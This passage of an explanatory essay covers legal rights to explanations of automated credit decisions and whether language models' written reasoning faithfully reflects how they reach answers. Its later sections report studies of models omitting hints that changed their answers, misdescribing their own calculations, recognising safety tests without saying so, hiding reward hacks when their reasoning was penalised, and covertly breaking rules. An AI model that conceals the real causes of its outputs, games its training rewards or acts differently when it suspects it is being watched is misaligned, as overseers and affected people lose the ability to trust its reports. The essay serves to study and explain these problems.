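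The bank could discover this without a readable formula by changing the address in each file and running the model again. Krishnan is therefore partly right. People don't always need to understand the whole model to justify a decision, but they do need to know whether any objectionable factor affected the decision. When the possible objectionable factors are few and familiar, such as race, sex and address, direct tests may be enough. But these tests cover only the factors someone thought of, and nobody would think to test for red sports cars. An interpretable model is safer because a reader may notice a factor that nobody was looking for.

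### What the law requires

Babic and colleagues say that a right to a justification is what really matters to people, not a right to an explanation. The laws on automated credit decisions mostly provide a right to an explanation, partly to help people challenge the justification.

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna that referred the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led the operator to refuse her.

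The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Court ruled that this gives them a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the score Dun & Bradstreet sent the customer differed from the one used to refuse her, the company has to explain the difference.

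That rules out an attractive reason that someone thought of afterwards. A bank that blamed the applicant's debts would fail, since its formula did not include them. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not satisfy the Court either, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could, for example, write to the applicant that she would have scored 11 with no missed payment, or 9 with an address outside District D.

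The Court said the right exists mainly so that people can express their view of an automated decision and challenge it, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. When Gyevnar and colleagues wrote about the GDPR in 2023, no court had settled whether it contained a right to an explanation. They discussed a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that such a right could be an illusion, because companies might keep making poor decisions as long as they supplied some explanation, even one that nobody could use to challenge the outcome. The 2025 ruling reduces that danger by requiring an explanation that people can use to challenge the decision, but it does not require the decision itself to be good.

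It also leaves open how people can check what a company tells them. An expert in the Austrian case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its mathematical formula, along with the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score. The customer could then have tested whether the company's account was accurate. The Court did not require this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore be able to compare an explanation with the formula when the customer cannot.

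#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision. It covers decisions that organisations base on the outputs of certain high-risk systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it could cover a loan officer's decision that relies on a score. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

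On paper, Article 86 already applies, even though the main duties for many high-risk systems have been postponed. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A week before that date, amendments came into force that postponed those duties until 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the postponed group includes systems that assess creditworthiness. But the postponement applies to parts of Chapter III of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments did not change dates they did not address.

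Article 86 may have little practical force yet. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk belong to the postponed part of the Act. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, the Act will cover most high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. A bank that already uses a scoring model might therefore not have to give its customers explanations under Article 86 until it significantly redesigns the model, though a court could interpret the text differently. The bank would still have to comply with the GDPR.

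#### American credit notices

American law separates the two duties most clearly. A refusal notice must name factors the lender actually scored. It may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the lender followed its internal policies, so the bank's phrase about its "responsible lending policy" would not be enough.

The lender does not have to show that its reasons were good ones. The official commentary gives the example of a scoring system that counts the age of an applicant's car. If the car's age was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. Other rules, such as those against discrimination, determine whether the lender may use the factor at all.

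In the United States, the applicant could therefore receive a lawful notice that listed "address" as a reason without defending its use. She would have an explanation but no justification, though she would at least know what to challenge.

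## Checking a language model's account of its own reasoning

A bank that replaced its formula with a language model could ask the model for the reasons behind each refusal. A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Given the applicant's file, the model could write two paragraphs about her payment record and then recommend a refusal. It would produce both by the same process, and nothing in that process requires the paragraphs to describe what led to the recommendation.

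### Reasons written before and after the answer

Chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, and it often makes the answer more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, calculates 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

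These steps may explain the answer, because the model's own text becomes part of its input. Once it has written "13", it can use that number in the next step. The steps also justify the answer, since anyone can check them and see that 30 is right. But this triangle is common in textbooks, and a model might have memorised its perimeter and written the same steps anyway. In that case, the steps would still justify the answer, but they wouldn't explain how the model reached it.

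Models learn to write from text in which people mostly show why an answer is right. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning to what a tutor might tell a student. A tutor's explanation usually leaves out how she first solved the problem, and people who do try to report what caused their choices are often wrong.

Moshkovitz and colleagues classify chain of thought as a post-hoc explanation, alongside methods such as feature attribution. That fits an account requested after the model has answered, because such an account cannot have influenced the answer. Reasoning that comes before the answer may have helped produce it, so we need to check whether the answer depended on that reasoning and whether it also depended on something the reasoning leaves out.

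### Adding 36 and 59

Barez and colleagues summarise the best-known example of a model misdescribing its own calculation, which comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then used an attribution graph to trace how it got the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that were active for one prompt, showing how much each contributed to later features and to the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can match to something recognisable, such as a number near 60. Because the graph is based on the network's activity, the researchers could trace the calculation without relying on what the model wrote about it.

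They found features that worked like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others that calculated more exactly. Together, such features can add 36 and 59 without carrying. The rough sum puts the total in the nineties, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, so the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, write the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It did not mention any lookup. This account fully justifies the answer, because it proves that the sum is 95, but it is a poor explanation of how the model got there. An engineer who believed it would look for faults in the carrying the next time the model got a sum wrong.

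The model gave this description after it had answered, so the example is weaker evidence about chain of thought. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps, in which a cosine came to 0.8, and arrived at 4. According to their analysis, it had worked backwards from the hint and produced the value 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The steps did not reveal that the answer came from the hint, and they did not justify the answer, because they relied on a number the model had made up.

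An attribution graph is itself an account of the model and can be wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that changing an internal feature often affects several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs. They also warn that several features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one does. Researchers can at least test the account of the addition by suppressing the features for the rough sum. If the account is right, the model should then tend to give answers with the right last digit but the wrong size.

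### The hint test

Most people who use a language model can't see its internal activity, but they can change the question. The standard test of written reasoning needs little more than that. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set it out for multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer, say A.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C, and add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
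3. Ask again, and keep the case only if the model now answers C.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The result is

mention rate = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, the hint changes the answer to 200 of them, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200. The mention rate is 25%. The other 800 cases don't count, because the hint made no visible difference to the answer and the reasoning need not mention it. In the 200, the hint must have contributed because nothing else changed, just as when we changed one fact in the loan formula. To rule out chance variation, Zaman and Srivastava had the models always choose the most probable next piece of text.

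The fourth step is difficult because searching for the word "professor" would also count reasoning that mentions the hint only in a final check, after working towards the answer in some other way. Zaman and Srivastava used a second language model as a judge, and it agreed with their labels 80% of the time. With that much error, a gap of a few percentage points between two models may not reflect a real difference.

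Miles Turpin and colleagues pioneered this work in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one of their hints, they put solved examples before the question, and the correct option in those examples was always in the same position. The models often followed this pattern to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

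Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models with hints that stated an answer outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which they were substantially more faithful, but that comparison used only hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people.

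Smaller models have lower mention rates. Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the mention rate was 20% or less for every model, set of questions and type of hint. It was close to zero when they put the hint in the question's formatting code or marked the suggested option with black squares. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports systematic underreporting across more than 9,000 test cases.

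Several generations of models have shown low mention rates, so the effect is real. But ordinary questions don't contain a planted answer, so a mention rate of 25% does not mean that three quarters of a model's everyday reasoning is false.

Some failures appear without any hint. Arcuschin and colleagues, whom Barez and colleagues cite, found models that made a mistake in one step and silently used the right value later. For example, a model might calculate a triangle's third side as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and get the right perimeter. The written steps would have given 33. A careful reader can catch this, but reasoning that conceals a hint may be consistent, and a reader can detect it only by comparing the answer with the one given to the original question.

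### Is leaving something out the same as being wrong?

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have concluded too much from the hint test. A network spreads its computation over a huge number of units, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave most of it out. A model that doesn't mention the hint may therefore have given an incomplete account rather than a false one.

They took the cases that had failed the hint test, replaced the model's reasoning with three dots, and checked whether its answer changed. If it did, the answer had depended on the reasoning, and the case passed. More than 20% of the cases passed in many of their settings, and 60% did in one. Another test, which alters the model's weights to make it unlearn a single step of the reasoning, gave higher pass rates for some models and lower ones for others.

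Passing these tests shows that the written reasoning affected the answer, but not that it included everything else that did. A hint may lead the model to write a one-sided argument for C, which may then lead it to answer C. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that unmentioned hints work partly in this way. The bank's language model could do the same with an address. Reading "District D" might lead it to write a paragraph emphasizing the missed payment. That paragraph would make a refusal more likely, but the applicant would never find out that the address had prompted it.

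Their other argument comes from asking the same question many times. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its attempts should include it. They generated 128 answers to each question, kept those that switched to the hinted option, and calculated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

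Here n is the number of answers that switched, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For the hints in formatting code or black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

The 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can score almost that high on this measure while leaving the hint out of nine answers in ten. Suppose 40 answers to a question switched and only four of them mention the hint. The chance of seeing a mention is 10% with one attempt and 1 − C(36, 16) ÷ C(40, 16), or about 88%, with 16. Most users read a single answer, so in this example their chance would be 10%. The results do show that the models were able to mention the professor. They also suggest that the models leave out the other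 two hints for some more persistent reason than brevity.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. For someone judging a decision, though, whether the missing factor was decisive matters more than whether we call the account unfaithful or incomplete, and the hint test selects exactly the cases where it was decisive. Barez and colleagues (2025) published the first version of their paper five months before this criticism appeared. In the November 2026 version, they accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but maintain that any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning is dangerous.

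### Comparing the reasoning with the network's activity

Researchers can now look for omissions without first planting information for the model to omit. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method from Anthropic that uses two networks. The first turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a sentence or two of English, and the second tries to rebuild the snapshot from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the English has to preserve much of the information in the snapshot.

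Anthropic used this method on its model Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model did not blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. However, the readout of its internal activity contained phrases such as "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the readout showed recognition of a test more than 5% of the time, but in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it in its written reasoning.

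This is good reason to think that the network represented something its stated reasoning left out, but weaker evidence that what it left out caused the model's behaviour. The readout might include a wrong phrase that didn't make the reconstruction less accurate, and a model could register that a scenario looks artificial but still refuse for the ethical reasons it gave. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the internal signs that the model recognised the scenario as artificial and see whether it still refused.

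Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a similar idea to judge individual passages of reasoning. For each piece of text the model writes, their method describes which ideas emerge inside the network, how they pass from layer to layer and which of them appear in the text. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to recognise unfaithful reasoning. The classifier learns from passages that someone has already labelled, so it can be no more reliable than the test used to label them.

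### Rewarding the way reasons look

Models trained by reward sometimes find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change it just enough to pass the automatic checks. If developers penalise the model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

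Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives evidence on which of these happens, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
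| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but it had grown. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 would have been silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

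In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in openness. This was a single small experiment, and even at the end the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. But it is a clear case of what Herman had predicted for explanations in general, that they come to suit whoever scores them. Rewarding acceptable-looking reasons rewards plausibility, which a model can improve without changing what determines its answers.

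According to the report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's policy is to avoid using the output of its reasoning monitors "as a training signal", so that the reasoning remains useful for finding bad behaviour.

Rewards can also make reasoning less informative even when no one is trying to change its content. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model must track a series of coin flips. When developers penalised long reasoning, the model began using abbreviations that readers could not interpret with certainty. It had to record the coins to get the answer, but the penalty discouraged recording them in a readable form.

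Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer, with kinds of hint that the first stage had not covered.

| | With the first stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
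| Mentioned the hint's influence after reward training | 94% | 10% |
| Answers that silently exploited a hint | 6% | 88% |

The first stage alone raised the rate of mentions only from 8% to 42%, and most of the remaining rise came during reward training. The model still learned to exploit the hints, but it reported doing so more often, which is what matters to someone checking its reasoning. These figures don't show how often the model said it had used a hint that made no difference, and a model trained to admit using hints might well do that. Researchers could find out by running the hint test on the cases it usually discards, where the answer stayed the same.

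### Does chain of thought count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a language model's stated reasoning does not explain its answer unless someone has checked it. They set four conditions for reasoning to be a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning and not on some other factor. The reasoning must be complete, including every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. It must also be sound, following the proper standards of the subject, such as logic or law.

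The first three fit the usual meaning of faithfulness, but the fourth, soundness, does not. If a model got a perimeter wrong because it forgot to take a square root, and its stated reasoning showed that mistake, the reasoning would be unsound but completely faithful. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can really reason badly, but they then call all four jointly necessary. Soundness is a test of justification, and an evaluator should apply it separately.

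To estimate how often researchers rely on unchecked reasoning, they also had a language model, GPT-4o, sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by what each one claimed. In 21.7%, the main method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. This was the case for 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o worked from excerpts, and they measure how often researchers trust the reasoning, not how often that trust is misplaced. Still, a doctor who reads a model's reasoning to diagnose its mistakes needs that reasoning to be faithful.

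The opposing argument is based on tasks that a model can't do without writing out steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its description of its method didn't have to match how it got the answer. On a long calculation, a model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later, in which case the text must contain at least some of what the answer depends on. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment with difficult science questions in which two Gemini models could not disguise their reasoning as work on a different subject without a significant loss of accuracy. *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an article in The Decoder, reports that most models also rarely succeed when researchers ask them to reshape their reasoning, and that they succeed even less often on harder tasks. Cheng points out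 that Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's.

A study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, reported by The Decoder, gives direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can affect what it does. Researchers edited the reasoning of models that sometimes broke rules covertly. The models broke the rules more often when the researchers deleted remarks about possibly being in a test, and less often when they inserted such remarks.

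These findings are compatible with the low mention rates. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so the hint test covers cases where the model least needs written reasoning. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show that a model makes little use of the steps it writes in a long proof. Even when a model needs its written steps, they may leave out something important. It may have to write down every figure in a calculation but never have to write down why it preferred one method, or one applicant, to another.

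The reasoning a model needs to write down can also change from one version to the next. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, predicts that larger models will rely less on written reasoning. It also lists length penalties and accidental pressure during training among the things that could make that reasoning less revealing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently redesigned its models so they can compute for longer before producing each piece of their reasoning. More of the work may then go unwritten, and a hint test result from last year's model may not hold for this year's.

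The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chain of thought for communication and for spotting misbehaviour. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all of it is faithful, and they recommend combining it with causal tests. The evidence supports treating a model's reasoning as a source of hypotheses about what the model did. Any shortcut or improper factor mentioned in the reasoning is well worth investigating, but the absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence that nothing improper played a part.

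A model's written reasoning deserves least trust on tasks like recommending a loan decision, because the model could easily recommend a refusal without writing anything first. The bank can still change the applicant's address and run the model again, but it should run both versions several times, since a language model's answers can vary by chance. It should base the reasons in its refusal letter on those comparisons and use the model's written reasoning only to decide what to compare.
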